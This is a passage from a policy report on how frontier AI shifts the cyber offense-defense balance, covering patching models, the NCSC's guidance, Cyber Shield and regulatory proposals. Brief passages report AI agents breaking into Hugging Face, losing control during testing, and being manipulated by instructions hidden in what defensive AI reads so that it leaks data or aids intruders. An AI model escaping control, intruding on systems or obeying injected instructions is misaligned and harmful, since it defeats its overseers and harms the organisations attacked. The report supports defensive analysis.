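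They then apply the idea to zero-days. Suppose a program has N flaws, attackers find A of them and defenders find D, and what one side finds has no connection with what the other finds. Defenders have missed a share (N − D)/N of the flaws, so the average number that attackers know about and defenders don't is

A × (N − D)/N.

If software has 100 flaws, attackers end up with 9 zero-days when each side finds 10 flaws, 25 when each finds 50, and 9 again when each finds 90. When both sides have found few flaws, they have mostly found different ones, so more searching by both sides gives attackers more flaws that nobody has fixed. Once defenders have found nearly all the flaws, attackers have few that only they know about.

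Garfinkel and Dafoe treated a better tool for finding software flaws as equivalent to more effort spent searching. They thought automated searching might well help attackers at first, but would clearly favour defenders if it let them find a large majority of their flaws and find them faster than programmers added new ones.

Growth eventually favours defenders when they can cover every point of attack and win wherever they do. But in a model of missiles fired at a ship, growth favours the attacker at every scale, because any interceptor can miss and the ship probably can't surround itself with a solid wall of them.

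### A model with incomplete patching

Software often fails that last condition, because a flaw that its maker has found and fixed remains on every unpatched system. The following model adds patching, using invented numbers for illustration.

Attackers and defenders each independently find a share *x* of a program's 100 flaws. Defenders write a patch for every flaw they find, and a share *u* of systems get each patch in time. Attackers therefore know 100*x* flaws. For each of these, there is a chance *x* that defenders found it too, in which case it is closed on a share *u* of systems. Averaged over systems, the number of flaws attackers can use is

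100 × *x* × (1 − *u* × *x*).

| Share of flaws each side finds | All systems patched in time | 80% patched in time | 40% patched in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.0 | 16.8 | 18.4 |
| 62.5% | 23.4 | 31.25 | 46.9 |
| 95% | 4.75 | 22.8 | 58.9 |

If every system gets every patch, this model is the same as Garfinkel and Dafoe's with equal effort on both sides. As both sides get better at searching, the number of usable flaws peaks at 31.25 and then falls if 80% of systems are patched in time, but it keeps rising if only 40% are. The peak comes where *x*, the share of flaws each side finds, equals 1/(2*u*), where *u* is the share of systems patched in time. If fewer than half of systems are patched in time, better searching therefore never starts to help defenders.

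Even when the number of usable flaws falls, defenders may end up worse off than they began. At 80% patching, there are 22.8 usable flaws at the end, compared with 16.8 at the start. More than five in six systems must get patches in time for there to be fewer usable flaws when both sides find every flaw than when each side finds a fifth of them. Verizon reported a patching rate of 54% for gateways and similar devices over a whole year, which is far below that threshold.

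The gap between updated and neglected systems also widens as both sides find more flaws, which the average doesn't show. Suppose the same 80% of systems get every patch and the other 20% get none. When each side finds 20% of the flaws, an updated system has 16 usable flaws and a neglected one has 20. When each side finds 95%, the updated system has fewer than 5 and the neglected one has 95. In 2025, British officials predicted a similar divide between organisations that keep up with AI-enabled threats and those that fall behind, according to Security on Screen's *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'*.

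In this model, safeguards matter because they can keep attackers from finding as many flaws as defenders do. Suppose there are 100 flaws, and defenders find 60% of them with a restricted AI model while attackers find only 20% with older tools. If defenders patch 80% of the flaws they find, attackers have 10.4 usable flaws. Once attackers gain the restricted model's abilities and also find 60%, they have 31.2. If defenders have raised their patching rate to 95% by then, attackers still have 25.8, mostly because defenders never found 40% of the flaws.

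The model treats all flaws as equally useful and leaves out new ones. It may also make defenders look safer than they are, because an attacker often needs only one way in. Reducing the number of usable flaws from 31 to 23 won't stop that attacker, though reducing it to 5 might stop one who has to combine several.

### How often two searchers find the same flaw

Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed that attackers and defenders discover flaws independently, but they suspected that highly tuned search tools would make the two sides' discoveries overlap more. That would favour defenders, because if attackers mostly find flaws that defenders have already found, each patch removes one that attackers were likely to use.

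Before AI models were used to look for software flaws, different people seldom seemed to find the same one. CyberScoop reported that a RAND study of more than 200 secret zero-days put the chance of someone else discovering one at 5.7% a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found that 12.7% of the flaws in its data had more than one discoverer, with rates from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. An earlier count in CERT/CC's *Independent Discovery* found more than one discoverer for only 15 of 668 Chrome flaws, or 2.25%.

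In early 2026, software maintainers noticed more duplicate bug reports. Willy Tarreau wrote that the Linux kernel's security list was getting duplicates every day, "something that never happened before" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained of "enormous duplication" by people using the same tools, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List*. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bagnall, 2026) estimates that perhaps a third of valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, were reported more than once.

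Two teams can find the same flaws because they have similar tools, or because each is finding a large share of all the flaws. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws and another, working independently, finds 30, of which 12 are the same. The first team has found 12 of the second team's 30, or 40%, so it has probably found about 40% of all the flaws, which implies a total of about 100. But if similar tools led both teams to the same flaws, the true total is higher, and more flaws remain than the teams think.

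Tests suggest that similar tools explain at least part of the overlap. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search 20 software projects as they stood in January 2025, then compared the results with the 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Among bugs of the same type, separate runs of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times more than with the maintainers' fixes. Other models favoured the same types of bug, such as wrong arithmetic. The study covered bugs of every kind, but if security flaws follow the same pattern, defenders who search by hand will tend to fix different flaws from those that attackers find with AI.

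One AI search often misses flaws that another finds. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten models on 95 flaws that AI had discovered earlier. On average, a single pass found only 68% of what the same model found in four passes. The ten models' 40 runs together found 84 of the flaws. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three models three attempts at each of six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos. GPT-5.5 found three, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Six flaws is a very small sample, but the result suggests that attackers with weaker models will miss much of what defenders with a stronger one can find.

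In the worked model, overlap between the flaws attackers and defenders find matters most when both sides have found few. At 80% patching, complete overlap would cut attackers' usable flaws from 16.8 to 4 when each side finds 20% of flaws, but only from 22.8 to 19 when each finds 95%. At 95%, defenders know nearly every flaw attackers know even without complete overlap, so most of the remaining danger comes from unpatched systems.

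Overlap also gives defenders less time, because someone else may already have found the flaw they are quietly fixing. One contributor to the oss-sec mailing list (2026), where open-source developers discuss security, argued that people should treat any flaw found with a language model as publicly known. Bagnall replied that releasing fixes together had become more important in one respect, since language models also make it easier to turn a patch into an exploit.

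### Chismon's argument for attackers

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, gives two main reasons for thinking that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. His September 2026 NCSC post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, opens with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face technical problems while defenders face political ones. Technical problems tend to have definite answers. As Martin summarises the argument, either the exploit works or it doesn't, and malicious code either "calls home" or stays silent. So an AI agent can try something, see the result and try again.

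Defenders rarely get such a clear answer. A quiet week may mean that a new firewall rule stopped every attack, that nobody attacked, or that an intruder got in unnoticed. Defenders also have to make changes to the live systems they are protecting. A patch that takes down a remote-access gateway, or a rule that stops orders going out, can do as much harm as an attack. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. This loses defenders much of AI's speed, while attackers can let their agents fail as often as they like.

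This argument is more convincing about changes to live systems than about finding flaws. A defender who runs an exploit on a test copy of a program gets the same clear result as an attacker, which is how OpenAI's agents could work through nearly a thousand Linux flaws. Attackers don't always get a clear signal either. An intruder who wants to stay hidden can't easily tell whether a security team has noticed, and a spy who gets caught may lose months of work.

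Chismon doesn't claim that the disadvantage is permanent. He calls safe autonomous defence an unsolved problem, and the NCSC is building Cyber Shield, a system in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses in government networks. He also proposes judging each automated action partly by how far it reaches and how easily someone can reverse it. Cutting one laptop off the network for ten minutes is much less dangerous than rewriting the rules for every machine in a hospital.

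### The case for defenders in the long run

Optimists reply that software owners see their code before attackers do, can test it before release, and have many more people on their side.

Unlike patching, testing before release protects even organisations that never install updates, because the flaws it catches never reach customers. In the worked model, it leaves fewer than 100 flaws for both sides to search for. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, gave eight AI models 265 code changes, nearly all of which had introduced a real vulnerability into Firefox, OpenSSL or another important program. The best model correctly explained 78.1% of the flaws and the worst 32.5%. All eight missed the same 23 flaws.

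A review by the best model would therefore have missed more than a fifth of the flaws. An attacker with a similar model would probably miss many of the same ones, but only until a stronger model appeared. Developers would have to search old code again with each new model, and again send out patches for the flaws they found.

Saxe stressed the number of defenders in arguing for wide access, and that number helps most when defenders can share their work. If a thousand companies use the same software and one finds a flaw, all can benefit. But attackers choose whom to strike and when, as Lohn notes. When they attack one company, the security staff at the other 999 can't help it.

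Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cyber conflict at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* that AI suits defence because it is good at spotting patterns in large datasets and poor at the creativity and deception that attacks on important targets require. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they took 17,600 actions in four days, and Hugging Face detected them quickly with the help of its own AI agents. Its staff then tried to analyse the intrusion with Anthropic's models, but the models' safeguards blocked them.

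The results on Zero Energy count against the claim about creativity, because the models found their own way through a network with no planted route. The claim about deception has held up better, because Irregular measured almost no improvement in evasion between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. But stealth matters much less to a ransomware gang that can finish in three hours than to a spy who needs to stay in a network for a year.

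*Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says defenders could gain more than attackers if AI can do defensive work reliably and defenders keep up with faster discovery of flaws. It calls that outcome "far from guaranteed".

The US National Academies expect AI to favour attackers first, but think defenders may later gain a "structural advantage" because AI defences work better the more of a network they can see, and owners can see far more of their own networks than attackers can. In Galvin (2026), *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, co-author Paul England says the main task is to shorten the time between the attackers' advantage and the defenders'. Bliss warns that security will keep getting less attention than new capabilities unless organisations have incentives to improve it.

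That forecast is conditional and has no firm date. The National Academies also say there is no widely accepted way to measure how well AI does offensive or defensive work, so their judgement rests more on how the two kinds of work differ than on data. The rise in breaches this autumn is consistent with what they expect in the near term, but the later advantage they forecast is still untested.

### A cloud provider, a hospital and an old control system

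The premises of both arguments hold for some targets and fail for others.

| Premise | Large cloud provider | Small hospital | Old industrial control system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner sees the code first | For its own software | Rarely | Almost never |
| Defenders have the numbers | Yes | Only through suppliers | Rarely |
| The owner can test changes first | Yes, in stages | Partly | With difficulty |
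| Attackers get a clear success signal | Yes | Yes | For access, less so for physical damage |
| Defensive mistakes are costly | Yes, but often reversible | Yes, for patients | Yes, sometimes physically |

A large cloud provider comes closest to what the optimists describe. It writes much of its own software, employs security staff around the clock and controls the machines that need updating. It can install a patch on 1% of them first, watch for trouble and reverse the change if something breaks, which greatly weakens Chismon's argument. However, a mistake that gets through can still disconnect thousands of customers, and customers can leave a password exposed whatever the provider does.

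A small hospital buys nearly all its software, so its suppliers see the code first. It may have three people in IT and no spare copy of its patient-records system to test a patch on. It used to have some free protection because, as Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, skilled attackers were scarce and mostly spent their time on valuable targets. AI agents make it worthwhile to attack less valuable targets too.

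AI agents needn't be very good to make an attack profitable, as an invented example shows. Suppose a skilled hacker's time costs $20,000 and an attack on a small hospital has a 10% chance of bringing in a $50,000 ransom. The expected return is $5,000, so the hospital isn't worth attacking. If an agent costs $150 and succeeds only 2% of the time, the expected return is $1,000, and the attacker can try every small hospital in the country. A hospital can protect itself better by moving its email and records to a provider that handles updates, although its scanners and other equipment will mostly stay on site.

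An industrial control system runs physical equipment, such as the pumps and valves of a waterworks. If it is 25 years old, its manufacturer may no longer exist and the source code may be lost. Installing a patch, if there is one, could mean shutting off the water. In the worked model, a system that never gets patches has 100*x* usable flaws, so every improvement in searching helps attackers. Attackers don't need better searching to exploit flaws that are already known, and the NCSC expects that by 2028 they will likely use AI to exploit such flaws in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

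The owner can still keep the old system off the internet, which needs no patch. An attacker's AI agent can tell at once whether it has logged in, but not whether closing a particular valve will damage the plant, and it can't rehearse on the real equipment without revealing itself. These difficulties protect best against criminals in a hurry. But Computer Weekly reported that hostile states were behind three-quarters of attacks on critical infrastructure in Britain over the past year, and states can study a plant for months.

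### What would count as evidence for each side

Optimists would have a good case if each new model found fewer serious flaws in code that earlier models had already searched, because that would suggest defenders were getting close to finding them all. Firefox hadn't reached that point by November 2026, when OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 new high-severity flaws in it, months after researchers had searched it with GPT-5.5. If the next two models find 40 and then 10, the optimists' case will be much stronger, provided that quite different search tools also find little, since models with the same blind spots could all stop finding flaws while many remained.

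Breach rates would show whether the repairs reach users. If breaches fell at organisations that install patches promptly but rose at slow ones, AI would be helping defenders who can keep up, and installation would be the main problem. If breaches rose at the prompt organisations too, especially through zero-days, attackers would be gaining even against good defence. Incident responders reported an increase of 30% to 100% this autumn, but that figure combines all victims, so it can't be used to tell which is happening. Investigators could find out by recording how each intruder got in and whether a patch was available that day.

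Chismon's argument needs a different test, comparing organisations that let AI agents change live systems without human approval with similar organisations where people approve each change. If a varied group of the first kind had no more outages over a year, his main reason for expecting attackers to benefit more would be much weaker. Repeated serious outages caused by the agents would support his argument, even if the agents also stopped some attacks.

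## What organisations and governments need to prepare

An organisation can't control how good attackers' models become, but it can decide which of its machines a stranger on the internet can reach. The NCSC began there in its advice of 1 December 2026, which responded to the Zero Energy results. KBY Technologies lists the agency's three priorities in order:

1. Cut off from the internet anything that doesn't need it, and patch the rest "within hours (rather than days)".
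2. Replace or disconnect old systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor.
3. Strengthen the rest of the network with better sign-in, tested backups and practised recovery.

The NCSC admits that none of this advice is new. The order makes sense against an attacker whose agents can probe every system around the clock. An outsider can't directly attack a machine that is unreachable from the internet, even with a zero-day, so nobody has to be awake to defend it.

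Suppose a company has 40 machines open to the internet, and each has an independent 3% chance of having a flaw that attackers can use during the year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97⁴⁰, or about 70%. Patching fast enough to halve the risk on each machine lowers that to 45%. Cutting from 40 machines to 8 instead lowers it to 22%. A human attacker might have tried only a few of the 40, but an AI agent can try them all for very little money.

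Patches may still arrive faster than staff can install them. The NCSC has warned of a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers old flaws. It advises organisations to secure equipment at the edge of the network first, then work inwards, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. It also recommends automatic updates, and ranking flaws by risk where that isn't possible, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reports. Ranking by severity can miss an attack that chains four minor flaws. Starting at the edge partly makes up for this, because such an attack, if it comes from the internet, usually has to begin on a machine the attacker can reach.

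### An old gateway at the pump company

The pump company first has to take stock of its systems. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities* recommends identifying all of them and which can be reached from the internet. It lists administrators' login pages, old systems and the controls of physical equipment as especially risky to leave exposed.

Suppose the search finds the remote-access gateway, its administration page, a supplier portal and a forgotten test server. The company can take the test server and the administration page off the internet the same day. For the gateway and the supplier portal, the NCSC asks whether the company knows what is exposed, maintains it fast enough, can detect suspicious activity, and can isolate and recover the system.

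The NCSC also suggests moving many systems behind a corporate VPN, an encrypted connection that staff must sign in to. At the pump company, the old gateway provides that connection. Putting the supplier portal behind it would leave only one exposed machine but make that machine more valuable to an attacker. The company should therefore patch the gateway first.

If the manufacturer still supports the gateway, the company can install the patch and switch on automatic updates. If not, the company needs a new gateway, and the NCSC advises it to assume until then that an attacker may already have got in. Replacing the gateway won't remove an intruder who has already come through it, so the company also has to look for unrecognised administrator accounts and change the passwords that staff used on the old gateway.

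If the new gateway takes three weeks to arrive, the company could limit remote access to weekdays from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. An attacker could still get in during those hours, but staff would be at work to notice.

The third priority is to limit the damage when an attacker gets in anyway. The NCSC recommends passkeys wherever possible. A passkey is a cryptographic key that stays on the user's device or in a password manager, so there is no password for an attacker to guess or capture through a fake website. Where passkeys won't work, the NCSC recommends a second proof of identity as well as a password, especially for administrators and remote access. At the pump company, a passkey would have made the administrator's account much harder for the attacker to take over.

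A company can rely on its backups only if it has tried restoring from them. Copying 20 terabytes back at 100 megabytes a second takes about 56 hours, and a test lets the company plan for that delay before an attack. It also needs a copy that attackers can't delete with a hijacked administrator's account.

Rehearsing the response to an attack settles in advance who may act, for example whether staff on duty at night can disconnect the gateway without ringing the managing director. In Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*, Paul Chichester of the NCSC calls such exercises the most useful single thing an organisation can do. He also says that network design will matter more in future because everyone has systems they can't patch.

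### Which defensive tasks to hand to AI

An attack that takes three hours leaves people little time to respond, so defenders would like AI to do it for them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance on the Australian government's cyber security site, recommends AI agents for repetitive, well-defined, low-risk work. According to Martin, Chismon suggests starting with tasks such as summarising threat intelligence for human analysts. If a summary is wrong, an analyst can catch the mistake before anyone changes a live system.

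For riskier jobs, Chismon's framework judges an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Here is how two actions at the pump company might compare:

| Test | Suspend one salesperson's account for an hour | Patch the only gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Reach: how much does it touch? | One person | Everyone working remotely |
| Impact: how bad is a mistake? | An hour's lost work | Remote work stops, perhaps for a day |
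| Criticality: how vital is the system? | Not very | Very |
| Predictability: is the result known in advance? | Yes | Less so on an old device |
| Reversibility: can someone undo it? | In seconds | Only with a working copy of the old software |

The company could reasonably let an agent suspend the account at three in the morning. It should still limit the agent to, for example, five suspensions an hour, because otherwise an attacker could trigger alarms on all 300 accounts and have the company's own defences lock everyone out.

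The gateway is harder, because the NCSC wants it patched within hours but the tests suggest waiting for a person. A second gateway would resolve much of the conflict. An agent could install the patch on the spare, check that people can still sign in, and ask someone to approve the switch. If the patch failed, staff would go back to the first gateway. The tests measure the risk of acting, but the company also has to weigh the risk of waiting. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, losing remote access for a night may do less harm than leaving the gateway unpatched.

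Managers will still worry about giving an agent this power. Chismon says that if a botched defence took down a company's IT, some board members would think it hardly better than an attack, and they would have someone to blame.

Attackers can also target the defensive AI. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a July 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes attackers who hide instructions in what a defensive system reads, so that it leaks information or helps the intruder. A manipulated agent that can only write summaries does much less harm than one that can change firewall rules. Chismon says that agentic defence is not yet ready to be relied on, and that organisations should meanwhile keep improving their security in traditional ways.

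### Britain's Cyber Shield

The British government wants to solve this problem on a national scale. Under its planned Cyber Shield, "red" AI agents would probe networks for weaknesses and "blue" ones would defend them in real time. Each organisation would control the agents on its own systems. The NCSC is developing Cyber Shield with the government's science and technology department.

Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* sets out six functions that the system would need:

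- AI that is reliable and explainable enough to change live systems
- Secure cooperation between agents that belong to different organisations
- Automated discovery and repair of vulnerabilities
- Sharing of what one organisation's agents learn, so that others can contain the same threat
- Automated scanning to see how exposed the country is
- Rapid national measures, such as blocking malicious web domains

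The scanning already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair doesn't, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. The five tests suggest which parts could come first. Blocking a domain applies across the whole country, but people can check the domain beforehand and reverse the block quickly. An agent that repairs a water company's control system acts on only one organisation, but a mistake could interrupt the water supply.

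Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* says Cyber Shield would cover energy, water, healthcare, transport and finance. The NCSC's own plan gave no timeline, but Anne Keast-Butler, director of the NCSC's parent agency, GCHQ, spoke in May 2026 of having the capability working within five years. That could be as late as 2031, while the NCSC expects attackers to have open models as good as today's best in 2027. Unless parts of Cyber Shield arrive early, organisations will have to defend themselves without it in the intervening years.

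Security specialists told Computer Weekly they liked the ambition but doubted it would be achieved. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio said old equipment and slow patching would keep defence from running at machine speed, and public bodies might struggle to sustain the cost. Kevin Marriott of Immersive, which trains security staff, asked what would happen to the results of a large-scale scan. A scan mostly adds to the backlog if nobody has time to fix the flaws it finds.

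Michael Jepson of the testing firm CybaVerse objected that many break-ins start with weak passwords or badly configured systems, which he thought an AI agent often wouldn't flag. But experience with Artex shows that attackers' agents already chain such misconfigurations together, so a defender's agents should be able to find many of them too.

### The Five Eyes warning

Governments had been asking for faster action since the summer. On 22 June 2026, the heads of six cyber agencies in the Five Eyes countries addressed boards and executives in *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They wrote of the expected change in hacking and defence, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

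The June statement asked leaders to reduce what attackers can reach, patch faster, deal with unsupported systems, tighten access and prepare for incidents. The NCSC's December list covers the same measures, but calls for patching "within hours" where the June statement said "accelerate patching". The June statement also urged organisations to use AI in their defences. That is consistent with Chismon's caution three months later if organisations use AI to find flaws and spot intruders, and leave most changes to live systems to people.

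Software makers produced more fixes. By November, Martin reported, Horne was saying that major suppliers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. The open letter of 27 August also showed wide support in business. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* lists more than 100 technology companies, banks, insurers and consultancies among its signatories, but no hospital, local council, water company or electricity supplier.

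The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC later reported began in September, about three months after the warning. The agencies were right about the timing, and they were right to stress basic precautions because the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness. But three months was too short for many organisations to replace equipment they had neglected for ten years.

### Proposals from CSIS and OpenAI

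CSIS wants the American government to do some of the work that individual organisations can't, with the executive branch acting as a clearinghouse that ranks flaws and tells everyone which to fix first. The Linux kernel alone gets more than a thousand patches a month, so this could save a lot of effort. If 10,000 companies each spend an hour deciding whether the same flaw matters, that takes 10,000 hours, when one good team could answer the question for all of them. The clearinghouse would need strong protection, because a list of the worst unfixed flaws would be very useful to attackers.

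CSIS proposes a national system for tracking breaches and sharing warnings. CISA would design it, and a new federally funded research centre would take over routine data collection. Investigators could then spot similar attacks and see which flaws attackers were using. The system could also provide the figures missing from the debate over whether attackers or defenders gain more.

OpenAI published its plan, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, on 21 October, the day the PHP patch came out. The plan calls on governments to require AI developers, companies that host models or build products on them, and users to secure the systems they control. OpenAI also wants the industry to learn from incidents involving AI agents, including the one in which its own models broke into Hugging Face.

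Both plans call for more money. CSIS asks Congress to fund open-source developers, small and medium-sized businesses, and operators of critical infrastructure, including local utilities. It also wants a coalition of private companies to help with tools, money and expertise. OpenAI lists "underfunded maintenance and recovery" among the old problems that AI has made more urgent, and calls on AI companies and governments to bring about more investment.

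OpenAI and CSIS also both want defenders to have the strongest models. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a limited time to get advanced AI to defenders before attackers can easily get the same abilities. CSIS is more cautious about what access alone can do. It thinks the models help when defenders can also rank flaws quickly and repair them effectively, and it says the best results so far come from controlled tests and pilot projects. CSIS has the better account of the problem, because installing patches takes much longer than finding flaws.

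OpenAI has a commercial interest in its own proposals. It sells defensive AI through Daybreak, and its $1 billion in credits will bring in customers who may keep paying after the credits run out. New duties on companies that host models would also apply to those that host open-weight competitors. This commercial interest doesn't make the proposals wrong, and CSIS supports several similar ones. One way to judge a measure is to ask whether it would still be worth funding if defenders used another company's model. Funding for maintainers clearly meets that test, but a subsidy that people can spend only with OpenAI is harder to justify.

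The work also still takes a lot of labour. OpenAI recently used its latest models to find and fix security flaws across the company. According to its *Defense Factory*, this took more than 250 people working with the urgency of a live incident, whereas the pump company has 300 employees in total.

### Changing encryption

In early December 2026, officials added another job to the list. Two sets of AI discoveries about encryption became news within days of each other, and they are easy to confuse:

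| | Published lattice results | Undisclosed discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| What they concern | The mathematics behind planned replacements for today's encryption | Encryption now in use |
| What is public | Four papers from Anthropic, dated 30 November | That the weaknesses exist, but no details |
| Official response | The US standards agency, NIST, remains confident in its new standards | US officials urged a faster switch to new methods |

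Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some problems about lattices seem very hard to solve even for quantum computers, so cryptographers have based new encryption on these problems. One of Anthropic's papers describes a faster quantum attack on some of them. A panel of cryptographers found that the attack doesn't break the main new US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve, but advised organisations to keep moving to the new methods.

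The NCSC confirmed that the undisclosed discoveries are a separate matter. US officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat" from them. Outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are without the details, and publishing the details would help attackers.

Somebody who confused the two stories might think the new encryption is broken and put off the switch. That mistake would leave them relying for longer on the methods that prompted the officials' warning. Delay is especially risky for information that must stay secret for years, because adversaries are already storing copies.

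Most organisations will get new encryption through updates to their browsers, phones and cloud services. They have to find the systems these updates don't cover, such as equipment with encryption built in and programs they wrote themselves. If the pump company's gateway no longer gets updates, it won't get new encryption, which is another reason to replace it. The company should ask whether a replacement supports the new standards before buying it.

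### How prepared organisations are

Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 1,500 people, reports that 87% of security professionals were seeing more AI-driven threats but that few felt ready to stop them. Darktrace sells AI security products, and respondents can't always tell whether an attacker used AI, so the 87% is stronger evidence that they are worried than that AI-driven attacks have increased.

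Politicians have similar doubts. *Government slammed for 'complacent' cyber resilience stance* (Kelly, 2026) reports on a survey in which British MPs warned that the country was unprepared, soon after a House of Lords committee criticised the government's preparations. MPs know more about budgets than about networks, so their answers are weak evidence of how an attack would go.

Organisations' actual repair times are more informative. Verizon's 2025 figure for gateways and similar devices was a median of 32 days. An organisation at that median would have to work 32 times as fast to patch within a day, and the NCSC is asking for patches within hours. Some organisations have surely sped up since then, but a thirtyfold improvement across the economy in a year and a half would be remarkable.

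The NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks. It is most worried about those that don't meet Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic security, or its more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. It says such attacks would probably be detectable, at least on monitored networks.

### Who can't comply, and who would pay

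Some basic measures are fairly cheap. *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, by the British security firm fromIT, lists the firm's own prices, which start at £595 for Cyber Essentials certification, £2.50 a month per person for training and £4 a month per device for protection. At those rates, the pump company would pay £1,950 a month to train 300 people and protect one device for each. Certification would bring the first-year total to about £24,000, or £80 an employee. These are one supplier's lowest prices, and they don't include a new gateway.

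Keeping one person on watch at all times takes at least four full-time employees, because a week has 168 hours, and more are needed to cover holidays. If each costs £60,000 a year, an invented but plausible figure, the total is at least £240,000, ten times the cost of the basic measures. Small firms can realistically afford this only by sharing a monitoring service with many others. Even then, someone at the firm has to give the service permission to disconnect things at night.

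A hospital has more trouble with the NCSC's second priority. It may have a working scanner that runs on software nobody can update, and replacing the scanner could cost more than the hospital's whole security budget. Taking it off the network entirely might delay treatment. The hospital can instead put it on a separate part of the network, where it can only send images to one server. That is much cheaper than a new scanner, but it still requires a network engineer.

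Local governments have to pay for cyber security from budgets that also fund social care and roads, and preventing an attack doesn't win elections. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. Woollacott (2026), in *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, reports that operators of critical infrastructure need to invest much more. Both are probably right, but councils still need a source of funding.

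In poorer countries, staff cost less, but a gateway or a subscription to an American AI model may cost about as much as in London. Measures that depend on new equipment are therefore the least affordable there, while monitoring and rehearsals are easier to afford. Disconnecting unneeded systems costs little anywhere, so it is a good first step for organisations that can't afford the later measures.

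The people who benefit from better security are often not the ones who pay for it. When attackers shut down a hospital, patients bear much of the harm, and when they exploit a flaw in open-source software, the victims may have no connection to the volunteers who maintain it. This is a good argument for public money, as CSIS proposes, or for making software suppliers bear more of the cost. A water company can recover its spending through customers' bills if its regulator agrees, but volunteers have no customers to charge. Free AI credits can help volunteers find and fix flaws, but a council with a fifteen-year-old gateway needs a replacement and someone to install it.

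## Laws and government controls on AI models

The preparation that agencies recommend is mostly voluntary, but governments can also impose requirements on the companies that make AI models and software. The rules in force or proposed do one or more of five things: require disclosure, require testing before release, limit who may use a model, hold companies responsible for harm, or set security duties for makers of ordinary software.

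### Disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers.

SB 53 leaves the choice of safeguards to developers. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe this approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while government bodies check their claims. The resulting evidence is supposed to help legislators write better rules later.

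The law covers little ordinary hacking because it defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model carried it out with "no meaningful human oversight". Suppose criminals use a model to extort $2 million from each of 600 firms like the pump company. The losses would total $1.2 billion, but they wouldn't count as a catastrophe because they came from 600 separate incidents and a person chose every victim.

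New York and Illinois have followed California's approach. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum first fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at about the same time. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

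A report made within 72 hours can help the next victim, though not the victim of a three-hour intrusion. An audit could help earlier by showing that a company's monitoring doesn't work as its framework describes.

Companies' voluntary reports have left a lot out. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026. A month later, California's attorney general said the company had admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The two counts may use different definitions, but the gap supports the demands of Mackenzie Arnold, managing director for US law and policy at LawAI, an institute that studies AI law. Arnold wants mandatory incident reporting, power to investigate serious cases, and more visibility into how companies use their models internally.

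Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed requiring firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The disclosures would cover some of the work in which safeguards are often off. The proposal came out while a federal task force under Jay Clayton was working on how the government should deal with AI developers.

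### Testing before release

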